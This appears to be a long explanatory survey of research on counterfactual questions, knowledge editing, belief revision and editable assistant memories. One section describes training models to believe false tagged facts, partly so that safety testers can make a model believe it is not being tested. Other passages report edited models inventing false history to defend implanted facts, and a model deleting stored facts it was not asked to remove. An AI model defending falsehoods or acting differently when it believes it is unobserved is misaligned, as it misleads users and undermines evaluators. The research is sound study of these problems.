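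Some of these errors may come from different readings of the question. The prompts asked whether one event "logically" causes another, and a careful reader could accept that rain makes deserts expand but still doubt that a wet desert would suit cacti. The Eiffel Tower question has a much clearer answer. Both models are also out of date.

To see what finetuning does, the researchers trained small networks from scratch on an invented web of facts. Once a network could combine two facts it had learned, they trained it further on the three kinds of question in the first table. It soon learned to repeat the name in the premise, which answers the first kind correctly. It never did well when the premise was irrelevant, although such questions made up a third of the training data. GPT-4o and GPT-5 mainly fail in the opposite way. Yamin and colleagues attribute that failure to the training that companies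 give their models to keep answers factual, but they did not test this explanation.

The networks could learn the skill during their original training. When the researchers mixed in counterfactual questions, accuracy on even the worst of the three kinds approached 100%, and it rose faster when a special marker preceded those questions. So these networks can learn when to override a fact, but the ability is difficult to add after they have memorized the facts.

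### Newer models and longer questions

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The questions had no single right answer, and many came from websites where people discuss alternative history or invented worlds. Half of each score was the share of causal links that the answer stated clearly, and the other half came from a checklist written for that question. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human judges.

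GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.3. In answers that scored below 60, GPT-5.5 drifted from the premise 14.5% of the time, Claude 30.3% and Gemini 38.8%. Missing or unsupported causal steps were much more common, appearing in 49.3% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and about 61% of those from each of the other two. The models failed more often at working out a premise's consequences than at keeping to the premise. The scores don't show how often the predictions were plausible, because the grader checked whether an answer stated its causal links, not whether those links would hold in the real world.

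Unfamiliar content can make reasoning harder even when the model needs nothing from memory. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones, keeping the structure of each text and its questions the same. All nine models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details. The largest drop was 15.7 percentage points, for a small OLMo model on questions that required inference other than arithmetic or working with dates. Yet the models' wrong answers rarely matched the real article, so a wrong answer to a what-if question doesn't prove that the model fell back on the real facts.

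### Training a model to act on any fact in a tag

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a single model treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. They wanted this for safety tests, where researchers may need a model to believe, for example, that nobody is testing it. Synthetic document finetuning can implant such beliefs, but it needs a new training run for each set of facts.

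The researchers had a language model write about 10,000 false facts. These ranged from obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, to subtle errors about physics. Other models wrote documents that treated each fact as true. During training, a tag containing the fact came before each document, and the model learned to predict the document but not the tag. They also included ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, so that the model would learn when to leave the tag out of its answer.

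The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked simple questions about facts it had not trained on. Its belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. The same generator produced the training and test facts. On facts from two public datasets, the rate was lower, rising from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

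The trained model could combine a supposed fact with one it had already learned. In one example, the tag stated that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, and a user asked how long after Facebook's founding that was. The model used Facebook's actual founding year, 2004, and answered eleven years. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, it used most kinds of false fact nearly as often as models trained separately on each fact.

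It gave way more easily under challenge than those models did. In one test, after a user had twice said the answer was wrong, the trained model still held to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original. The trained model sometimes invented other false facts to defend the first. The researchers also trained an OLMo model in this way, and in one case its tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that Apple's own history gives Cupertino and 1976, the model blamed the confusion on a 2006 rebranding that never happened.

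Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which identifies the words made more likely by a network's internal activity partway through its layers. At each point they counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". Just after a false fact in the tag, the average count was 0.53 for the original model and 0.01 for the trained one. After a true fact, it was about 0.01 for both. By this measure, the trained model showed almost no sign of disbelief. But the count did not predict which false facts the model would defend when challenged, so it is weak evidence of how firmly the model held any particular fact.

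In a second stage of training, the researchers rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the tag. The belief rate rose further, but they warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, because they had trained the model on nearly the same thing they were measuring. It may have learned only to stop naming its source. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time after training on 1,000 or more facts, before any such reward. But it acted on the fact without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so most of its apparent belief came from following the tag.

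### Does supposing something require belief?

Someone testing a model's safety may need it to believe the premise, because a model that only pretends to believe it may behave differently. A museum manager who asks how a six o'clock closing time would affect school visits wants an answer that begins "If the museum closed at six", even though such an answer lowers the belief rate. A model that believed the premise might defend it against the real opening hours, as the OLMo model did with Apple's founding.

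Models can keep supposed facts apart from real ones, at least in simple cases. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave small models sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue" and "If things were different, the cup would be green". They found a small part of the model's internal activity that controlled which color it gave. A control they trained on one kind of context, such as fiction, also worked on others, including suppositions, memories and characters' beliefs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), by the same researchers, used stories in which Anna believes that a cup is blue when it is really red. The model stored both colors in the same way, and when it reached the question, a separate part of its activity selected between Anna's belief and reality. However, the stories always stated the real color or showed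 how it came about, and nothing the model had learned in training made a cup more likely to be red. They therefore did not test suppositions such as Paris being in Italy, which also require the model to override a fact in its weights.

Research on role-play covers some of that harder case. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible ether. Prompting made the model answer in character but barely changed how a probe of its internal activity scored such claims. Even after finetuning on 300 in-character answers, the scores moved only 5% of the way from the probe's typical score for false statements to its typical score for true ones. When a user challenged such a claim, the model defended it 14% of the time. More intensive character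 training moved the scores 12% of the way, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time.

Other evidence suggests that the separation can fail. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed written conversations to a Gemma model, including one in which the model gradually began to describe itself as a god. The model's internal signal for factual statements reversed on questions related to the conversation but stayed roughly the same on general ones. Slocum and colleagues had also found that a probe usually classified false facts in a prompt as true, although the models soon abandoned those facts when challenged. A long conversation built on a false premise may therefore be riskier than a single question.

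A system can also keep the record outside the model. *IfQA*, a test described in *CRiT-QA* (2026), puts a false supposition in the question and requires the model to combine it with real facts that it retrieves. *5W1H+Which* (2026) describes a design that stores such suppositions by giving each what-if question its own branch. The branch refers to a fixed copy of the stored facts and replaces only the premises that the user names. The answer must identify which conclusions follow from existing facts, which depend on the added assumptions and which conditions remain unmet. If a user asks how moving a service to the cloud next year would change maintenance, the system cannot later use that branch as evidence that the move took place.

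For the manager's question, the branch would replace the Friday closing time and keep the school bookings, the staff rota and the Sunday hours. Visitors asking at the same moment would still get the real Friday hours. But the branch changes only the stored sentences, so a model that learned the real hours in training would still have to ignore what it learned.

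## How far does one change spread, and how far should it?

Unlike a supposition, a correction persists, and so do the changes it causes in other answers. When the museum's Friday closing time changes to nine, some other answers should clearly change and some clearly shouldn't, but many cases are less clear, such as whether the café now stays open late.

### What a consistent believer should change

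Philosophers call this problem *belief revision*. The classic theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes an ideal thinker who sees everything that follows from their beliefs. On learning something new, this thinker accepts it, keeps their beliefs consistent and gives up as little as possible. If the new belief contradicts nothing they already believe, they add it. As Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, if there is a contradiction, the thinker should drop the beliefs that explain and inform the least.

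Suppose a system believes three things about Marta:

- Marta was born in Lisbon.
- Marta is a Portuguese citizen.
- Marta's first language is Portuguese.

A user then corrects her birthplace to Oslo. The system must remove the first sentence, because nobody is born in two cities. The other two are consistent with a birth in Oslo, so the system can keep them. Keeping them is right if the citizenship came from Marta's passport. If the system had only inferred the citizenship from her birthplace, it no longer has a reason to believe it, but the three sentences look the same in both cases.

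Now suppose the system also believes that people are citizens only of the country where they were born. Marta's birth in Oslo then contradicts her being Portuguese. The system could restore consistency by making her Norwegian, or by giving up the general rule and leaving her Portuguese. Choosing between them requires ranking beliefs by importance, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do that. Her first language is even harder to settle, because it depends on where she grew up and who raised her, and the correction mentions neither.

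AGM also treats each sentence as either believed or not. Bayesian theories instead give each sentence a probability, though someone has to supply the numbers. The new birthplace could then make Norwegian citizenship very likely and Norwegian as a first language fairly likely.

### Is there a right answer?

Hase and colleagues argue that researchers have been editing models without a clear account of what an edited model should believe. They describe twelve problems in three groups.

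One group of problems concerns what the right result of an edit is. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both be Canadian or both come from somewhere else, and nothing in the sentence shows which. The right conclusion can also depend on what the model already believes. Suppose every raven seen so far has been black, and the next object seen is a green apple. If the apple was the last unseen object in the world, this proves that all ravens are black, but if billions of objects remain unseen, it proves almost nothing. Edits also usually come without a source or evidence to help a model judge them. Some would have consequences that nobody can list. For example, if the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Finally, working out consequences takes computing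 time that a model may need for other tasks.

The tests also have problems. Experts could reasonably disagree about how likely a newly discovered animal is to be venomous once it is known to be a vertebrate, and averaging their answers could hide the disagreement. Some existing test sentences are too vague to judge, such as the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck. Most tests also replace true facts with false ones, although people mainly want to correct mistakes, which earlier research had found harder.

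The last group concerns whether language models have editable beliefs at all. A model trained on text by many authors may imitate whichever author suits the context, in which case an edit might change only one of the imitated speakers. Or the model may be more like a database, whose builders are responsible for keeping it consistent. Training on fixed text also gives a model no practice in revising beliefs. Its confidence is hard to edit too. A model can express 80% confidence in an answer by giving it a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80% sure", and an edit may change one without the other.

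### A test against an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues built a synthetic dataset for which they could calculate the right response to an edit. They used names and relations from Wikidata to generate 204 million tokens of simple sentences, with 100,000 facts to memorize. Some facts made others likely. For example, birthplace affected citizenship, and place of education affected occupation. They trained a language model with 83 million parameters on this text alone.

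The ideal reasoner was a statistical model that counted the facts in the same text and updated its probabilities after each edit. Suppose that after the correction it is 95% sure that Marta was born in Norway and 5% sure that she was born in Portugal. In its text, 90% of people born in Norway are Norwegian citizens, as are 4% of people born in Portugal. The probability that Marta is Norwegian is then:

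0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.857

The researchers edited the language model by finetuning a small number of added weights. The edited model gave the new fact every time, and its answers about other subjects barely changed. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model gave the reasoner's new answer only 1% of the time. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The reasoner's most likely answer for her occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's did not. The model also did not accept a sentence stating that the new fact was true.

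This was a tiny model that was poor at logic even before the edits, and the researchers tried only one editing method. Their standard is also open to dispute, because the reasoner estimates citizenship from birthplace and gives no special weight to sentences that state a person's citizenship directly. It would make Marta Norwegian even if many documents called her Portuguese, which assumes an answer to the earlier question about her.

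### Replies to the critique

Although some cases are hard, a test can keep to consequences that almost everyone accepts. For example, we don't need a theory of belief revision to conclude that a museum that closes at nine is open at seven. Hase and colleagues also suggest using events from after a model's training, so that the edits are true but the training data cannot already include them.

Editors can supply much of the missing context too, as Slocum and colleagues did with the background descriptions for their implanted facts. In a store, the museum's staff can record who made a correction, why they made it, and what should stay the same, for example "Marta was born in Oslo but is a Portuguese citizen".

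Some evidence indicates that models have beliefs to revise. Training on human feedback rewards truthful and consistent answers, which gives a model a partly coherent view of the world. Hase and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models sometimes learned more during finetuning from sources that had proved informative. This suggests that models can already weigh new evidence to some extent.

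The critique applies to more than weight editing. Correcting a sentence in a store raises the same question about Marta's citizenship, although a person can see that sentence and add another. Pinter and Elhadad argued in 2023 that language models are poor places to keep editable facts, and recommended updating documents instead. But Hase and colleagues consider editing necessary and want researchers to define its goals better.

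### The first tests of wanted spread

Researchers had already begun testing the clearer consequences. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) asked questions that depended on a chain of two to four facts, then edited one or more of those facts. One question asks which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in.

| Link in the chain | Before | After two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Who created WALL-E? | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
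| Who employed him? | Pixar | University of Glasgow (recalled) |
| Where is its headquarters? | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

An edited model should answer "Beijing". It has to use both new facts and recall the unedited one between them.

Zhong and colleagues chose chains of facts for which GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall every original link. Before editing, it answered 40.5% of the questions correctly. After editing with ROME, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly. Having it write out the steps raised this to 19.9%. They concluded that the editing methods hard-coded new answers without integrating them into the model's other knowledge. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) similarly suggests that because editing looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, it may find a hidden shortcut to that output and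 leave the meaning of the fact unchanged.

Zhong and colleagues also built MeLLo, which keeps edits as sentences outside the model. The model splits a question into smaller ones. For each, it gives a tentative answer and retrieves the closest edit. If the edit contradicts the answer, the model corrects the answer before moving on. With the same GPT-J, MeLLo answered 38.9% of the questions when it stored only the edits for one question at a time, but 14.2% when it stored the edits for 3,000 questions, so retrieving the right edit was a large part of the difficulty. The researchers later corrected the test set, in which some edits had contradicted others. *PokeMQA* (2023) added a check on every intermediate answer, because a model can reach the right final answer after a wrong step.

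*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests six kinds of effect with a benchmark called RippleEdits. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling. Its answers should change when asked for the professions of Prince's siblings, or for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. The edit should also hold when a question uses his full name, Prince Roger Nelson. Tyka Nelson should still be his sibling, and his mother should stay the same.

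ROME and two other weight editors averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact did best, beating ROME by an average of 29 percentage points on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. In at least 68% of the failures the researchers examined for each model and method, the model declined to answer or gave a new wrong answer instead of keeping the old one.

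People wrote the rules for what should change, and these rules quickly run into the difficulties that Hase and colleagues describe. Under one rule, siblings have the same mother. If Carminowe becomes Prince's sibling, either man's mother might have to change, or they might be half-brothers. Yet the expected answer in the example is that Prince's mother stays the same.

Researchers still use both tests. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses MQuAKE to compare edits to the first and second links of a chain. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses RippleEdits but warns that its scores cover only the edits that worked. In that study, between 18 and 99 edits out of 100 worked, so two methods' scores may cover quite different facts.

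### How a small edit could do wide damage

Weight edits can also change behavior that should stay the same. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that most methods preserved a model's general abilities for no more than a few dozen edits. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traced such side effects to correlations between facts in the model's internal representations.

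Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, propose a geometric explanation. Across many texts, the lists of numbers that a layer produces vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, where a direction is a particular combination of the numbers. A small push can therefore be minor in one direction and enormous in another. The researchers measure its relative size as:

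R = √n |c| / σ

Here n is the number of texts in the sample, c is how far the edit moves the layer's output along a direction, and σ measures how much the output varied along that direction before the edit. Dividing σ by √n gives the typical size of the signal along that direction, so R compares c with that size.

If there are 100 texts, an edit that moves the output by 0.1 in each of two directions can have very different relative effects. In the first direction, σ is 50, so the typical signal is 5 and the edit is a slight disturbance (R = 0.02). In the second, σ is 0.5, so the typical signal is 0.05 and the edit is twice as large as the signal (R = 2).

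The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The layer's output varies very unevenly. This holds in the models they measured. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest σ was about 128 million times the smallest.
- Each edit is small enough for a straight-line approximation to describe its effect.
- The directions stay roughly the same from one edit to the next. If they do, and every edit pushes the same way, ten edits that each have an R of 2 add up to an R of 20. In practice the weakest directions shifted quickly as edits accumulated, which could make the damage worse than this calculation suggests.

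A model may still answer well when R is large, because a direction with almost no signal may not matter much. Ren and colleagues therefore checked whether R rose as performance fell over a sequence of edits. The rank correlation between R and portability was −0.86 for ROME and −0.81 for MEMIT, where −1 would mean that one always rose as the other fell. For AlphaEdit, which restricts its changes to protect existing knowledge, the correlation was 0.35, too weak to distinguish from chance.

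Even the strong correlations are hard to interpret, since R and the damage could both grow with the number of edits without one causing the other. R also does not predict which methods will collapse. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single AlphaEdit edit pushed R above 1 in nearly all 4,096 directions of the layers measured, yet the model still gave 74% of the new answers after 1,000 edits. MEND failed completely after ten edits, although a single MEND edit pushed R above 1 in at most 14 directions. Ren and colleagues call their account a falsifiable hypothesis, and these results count against it as a general explanation.

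### Retrieved text against edited weights

Their comparison of methods is stronger evidence than the theory. Many earlier studies gave the model the beginning of the correct answer during testing, which made edits look more successful. Ren and colleagues had the models write answers freely and used another language model to judge whether these matched the intended answers. Its judgments agreed with people's in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

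One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to write out its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of answers it got right on ZsRE, a set of short factual questions, after a sequence of edits. SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning) does not change the model's weights. It retrieves the new facts as text and puts the relevant ones in the context.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
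|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 3% | 15.5% | 4% |
| SCR | 90% | 90% | 15.5% | 45% |
| AlphaEdit | 46% | 35% | 8% | 8% |
| GRACE | 38% | 3% | 15.5% | 4% |
| ROME | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The locality scores look low because the unedited model answered only 15.5% of the unrelated questions correctly. SCR and GRACE preserved that score, while AlphaEdit roughly halved it. GRACE stores edits outside the original weights and applies one when the model's internal activity closely matches its activity on the original question. But its edits rarely carried over even to rewordings of that question.

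SCR does less well on a stricter check that counts how many answers to unrelated questions stay word for word the same after sequential edits. SCR kept 46% of them unchanged, compared with 1.3% for AlphaEdit and 100% for GRACE. Many of the changes may have been harmless rewording, but adding text to the context clearly affected answers that had nothing to do with it.

ROME failed because edits accumulated. After a single edit to the same model, it scored 36% for reliability and 18% for portability. On Llama 3.1 8B, its reliability fell from 80% after one edit to 43% after 20 and 2% after 50. MEMIT's reliability was still 71% after 500 edits but had fallen to zero by 1,000.

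Ren and colleagues conclude that weight editing consistently damages a model's core abilities, but their results for AlphaEdit are more mixed. The reasoning model averaged 53.5% on five sets of mathematics problems before editing and 53.1% after 100 AlphaEdit edits, but it solved none after 100 ROME edits. However, AlphaEdit was sensitive to its settings and broke down under sequential edits on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The comparison did not include training on synthetic documents or StableEdit, which Ma and colleagues designed for long sequences of edits, so it is stronger evidence about the familiar editing methods than about weight changes in general.

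### Why reasoning models return to the old fact

AlphaEdit averaged about 35% over the four measures on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and 24% on the reasoning model. Ren and colleagues looked at individual failures to see why. In one, the edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called Hornax. The edited model began its reasoning with "Hornax", so the edit had changed its first response. It then described Hornax as the Latin name for Hercules, identified Hornax as the star, and answered that the constellation was Hercules.

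An edit of this kind changes what the model writes immediately after the question. As the model keeps writing, it draws on related facts that the edit left unchanged, and any of them can lead it back to the old answer. Here the star's name pointed back to Hercules. The researchers suggest that reasoning models may also store knowledge in a more distributed way and depend more on long stretches of text, though they did not test either idea.

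Wrong associations can spread as well. Another edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. Several Frankish kings were named Dagobert, and the edited model's output placed Eteocles at the Frankish court with three brothers. It gave his father as Clovis I, which was neither the new answer nor the original one.

### Consequences that the text did not reach

SCR did far better than the weight editors but missed more than half of the consequences in the ZsRE test, which included other names for the same subject, reversed relations and conclusions that needed a further fact. On the same reasoning model, its portability was 36% on a set of Wikidata facts. On ELKEN, whose items describe whole events, it was 53%. SCR had an advantage on ELKEN because it received the original description of each event, while the weight editors received separate facts extracted by GPT-4o.

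These scores don't show why SCR missed a consequence. The search may have failed to fetch the edit, the model may not have known the other fact it needed, or it may have had both and failed to combine them. On Llama 3.1 8B with 100 stored facts, fetching ten facts instead of one raised reliability from 80% to 97%, but portability only from 41% to 45%. A search based on the whole question can still miss an edit to a later link in the chain, which is why MeLLo searches again at each step.

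Size alone did not solve the problem either. Qwen3 14B, one of the largest models in the comparison, reached 29% portability with SCR after sequential edits. Much larger or newer models may do better, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama that Slocum and colleagues tested usually applied the facts in its prompt.

Combining weight editing with retrieval lowered portability. After all the ZsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B, portability was 46% with retrieved text alone and 27% when AlphaEdit had also changed the weights. The edits seem to have made the model less able to use the retrieved text.

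Adding the museum's new Friday hours to the store will therefore not guarantee a correct answer about a visit, a guided tour or the last bus home. Staff can add the most important consequences as separate sentences, but then they have to update those sentences at the next change too.

### The cost of each method

Editing a model's weights takes longer than storing a fact for retrieval, but the edited model answers faster. In a test by Ren and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, the weight-editing method AlphaEdit needed about 14 seconds for each edit, and the edited model then answered in 0.83 seconds. The retrieval method SCR needed almost no time to store an edit, but took 1.75 seconds to answer with 1,000 facts in its memory.

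At those speeds, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits take about 14,070 seconds, or nearly four hours. Each answer is then about 0.92 seconds faster, so the edits save time overall only after roughly 15,300 questions. A busy service could reach that within a day, but one whose facts change daily might never recover the time. AlphaEdit's answers are faster but less reliable, with reliability of 74% after 1,000 edits, compared with 85% for SCR.

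### Better edits in the context

Newer work tries to control how far edits supplied in the prompt spread. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on IKE, a method that adds three kinds of example to the prompt. For an edit about the newest iPhone, one example states the new fact, another rephrases it, and a third gives a neighboring fact that should stay the same, such as which iPad is newest.

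An earlier system learned to choose examples by trial and error and was rewarded only when the edit worked, so it tended to leave out the examples that protected neighboring facts. The new system, MO-IKE, also loses reward when the edit fails on a reworded question or changes a neighboring answer. On Llama 3.2 3B, it raised the success rate of edits from 87.1% to 91.1% and the share of neighboring facts that stayed the same from 41.0% to 63.4%. Success on reworded questions fell from 79.1% to 77.7%. More than a third of the neighboring facts still changed, and the main measures did not test whether the model could work out an edit's consequences.

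Reasoning can undermine edits in the context as well. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reason about images. In one example, the picture shows the Central Library of a university in Mexico City, but the edit identifies the place as Brasenose College, Oxford. While reasoning, the model detected the contradiction and rejected the edit. With IKE, Vision-R1 based its answer on the edit in 57.2% of cases when the edit matched the image and 10.8% when it contradicted the image. Each test used a different photograph of the same subject. Editing the weights by finetuning did not solve the problem, because the model could no longer produce its reasoning in the required format.

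Huang and colleagues instead trained a model once to weigh retrieved edits against what it saw, so that later edits needed no further training. It based its answer on the edit in 96.9% of cases where the two conflicted, and it used the edited fact as a step in the same share of questions that needed a chain of facts. Irrelevant edits affected its reasoning or answer on 2.4% of text questions and 31.9% of questions about images.

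## Can a growing store of sentences be kept correct?

In most tests of editing, researchers change a fact and ask the system about it soon afterwards. A store that people use for years is harder to manage, because the Friday hours may change several times and nobody may remember which sentences mention them. Millions of people now have a small version of this problem, because Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT store notes about their users in plain language and let users correct them.

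### Memories that users can edit

Google began rolling out Memory summary, a Gemini feature, in November 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that it sorts what Gemini has stored about a user into categories such as relationships, work and interests. Users can edit or remove the details and look through a history of changes. Google officially limits the feature to adult subscribers in the United States, though it also worked on a free account elsewhere.

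In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats" into Gemini. Gemini could then no longer answer how many cats Ellis had, but it retained a record that Ellis had made a change about cats. Ellis also found that Gemini gives inconsistent and incomplete answers when asked what it has stored, so its summary of stored information is the better place to check. The summary includes details from connected apps as well as chats.

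SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reported that Claude's memory changed in August. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the memory as a list of short files, one per topic, which users can read, edit or delete. If a user corrects a company's old name in one file, every later conversation should use the new name. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude stores sensitive topics such as health only if the user opts in. Deleting a chat no longer removes the memory entries that came from it.

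OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a high-level view that may omit details ChatGPT can still use. The list of sources under an answer may also be incomplete. If a user selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT brings the fact up less often but does not delete the original source. To remove a fact completely, the user has to check the summary, the saved memories, all chats including archived ones, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI may then keep a log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days.

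These memories are improving but are still often wrong. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* says that, by OpenAI's own figures, the long-term accuracy of ChatGPT's memory rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. Mistakes can enter at every stage, starting when a program writes the sentence to be stored.

### Writing: how a guess becomes a fact

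Users write few of these sentences themselves. In a typical system, a language model picks out facts from a conversation and rewrites them as short statements. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found that this rewriting can remove any sign of doubt. In one test, a user mentioned in passing that a colleague, Alice, had been promoted to administrator. Two memory products for developers, mem0 and LangMem, turned this into a confident statement of fact in every trial, while a simpler system that stored each message word for word never did.

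The wording mattered because another model used the memory to decide which of Alice's requests for access to approve. When the memory contained the flat statement that Alice was an administrator, though her real clearance was lower, all five models tested wrongly approved 81% of the requests. When "probably" was added to the statement, two models wrongly approved none and the other three between 24% and 40%. However, most models treated a statement with "reportedly" much like a flat one.

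The same thing can happen without anyone trying to deceive the system. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice really had been an administrator but later lost that status. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated the memory, and the model approved none of 16 requests. When the change happened elsewhere, the model wrongly approved 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem. A word-for-word store would also have missed the change, though any tentative wording it kept might have made the model more cautious.

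These tests were small and artificial, but they show a problem with inspecting a store. Someone who reads "Alice is an administrator" cannot tell whether the sentence came from an official record or a passing remark.

### Merging: recognizing the same fact

When a new sentence arrives, the system has to work out whether it updates one already in the store. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, using 468 of them for the final results. For example, the store might receive "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A question about Sagan's current team matches both sentences about equally well. When the system kept every sentence and searched by meaning, an outdated sentence came first for 53% of the questions.

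One solution is to keep only the latest sentence about each fact, which requires recognizing when two sentences are about the same fact. This is easy if both contain the full name "Marcelo Ebrard" but harder if the later one has only "Ebrard". The table shows how often the current fact came first in the search results.

| How the system recognized the same fact | Full names throughout | Short names after the first mention |
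|---|---|---|
| It didn't, and kept everything | 46.4% | 11.1% |
| Similar meaning | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exactly the same name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similar spelling | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| A list of alternative names | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Perfect recognition | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Even with perfect recognition, the search still had trouble matching a full name in the question to a short name in the store. Applying the spelling method to the question as well raised its score from 71.4% to 83.1%. Short names are common in real notes, where the museum's staff might write "the museum", "the main building" or just "we".

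Another option is to have a language model decide what to change. Murshed rebuilt a published method called ERASE, which finds the five stored facts closest to each new sentence and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. With GLM-4.6 as the model, the current fact came first 95.3% of the time in a test with 150 facts and full names.

With a smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B, the figure was 85.3%, and for 13.3% of the facts the search no longer returned any version. The model had deleted facts about people and organizations that the new sentence didn't mention. It chose to delete an entry 147 times, rewrite one 88 times and keep one 1,395 times. Mistaken deletions are harder to find than outdated sentences, because an editor may never notice that a sentence is missing.

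### Retrieving and reading: old and new together

If a store keeps old versions, the simplest fix is to sort the best search results by date. In the same tests, this put the current fact first for 92.5% of questions, up from 46.4%. But the old versions were still among the five results given to the model. GLM-4.6's answers improved only from 61.1% to 67.7% correct, and Qwen2.5 14B's fell from 55.8% to 32.9%.

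To test whether the old sentences were the cause, Murshed compared two systems that returned the same sentence first for all 468 questions. One kept old versions, which filled some of the other four places in the results, while the other had overwritten them. Qwen answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with the first system and 98.3% with the second. GLM answered 68.4% and 97.9% correctly. Since both systems returned the same top result, the other four results must have caused the gap.

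Search can also miss the right sentence, which caused more than half of TeachMe's remaining errors. And a model may fail to use a correction that is in its input. In one experiment in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Llama 3.1 8B read a text of about 6,000 tokens with one outdated fact, followed by a single sentence that corrected it. The experiment included only questions that required combining two facts and that the model answered correctly from a corrected text but wrongly from the old one. When given the old text followed by the correction, the model answered about 34% of these questions correctly.

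Accuracy fell to 9% when the correction appeared among 511 updates to other facts. Adding a similar amount of text that revised nothing did much less harm, so the drop came mainly from the competing revisions rather than the length. Selecting only the most relevant updates kept accuracy at 23.5%. On questions that needed a single fact, however, accuracy rose by 16.7 points as the number of updates grew from 1 to 32.

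This was one small, older model, and newer ones may follow corrections more readily. It is still safer to remove the museum's old hours when adding the new ones.

### When nothing announces the change

Sometimes no sentence in the store contradicts the outdated one. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan a commute by bike.

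Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios of this kind, which experts then checked. They hid the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and asked three questions about each scenario:

- **Direct:** does the user still commute by bike?
- **Misleading:** since the user rides every day, can you make a maintenance plan for the bike?
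- **Open:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

In half the scenarios, the new remark was about the old fact itself, as when someone who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a Portland apartment. In the other half, it reported a change in something else that affected the old fact, as with the broken leg. The table shows how often two of the models answered correctly.

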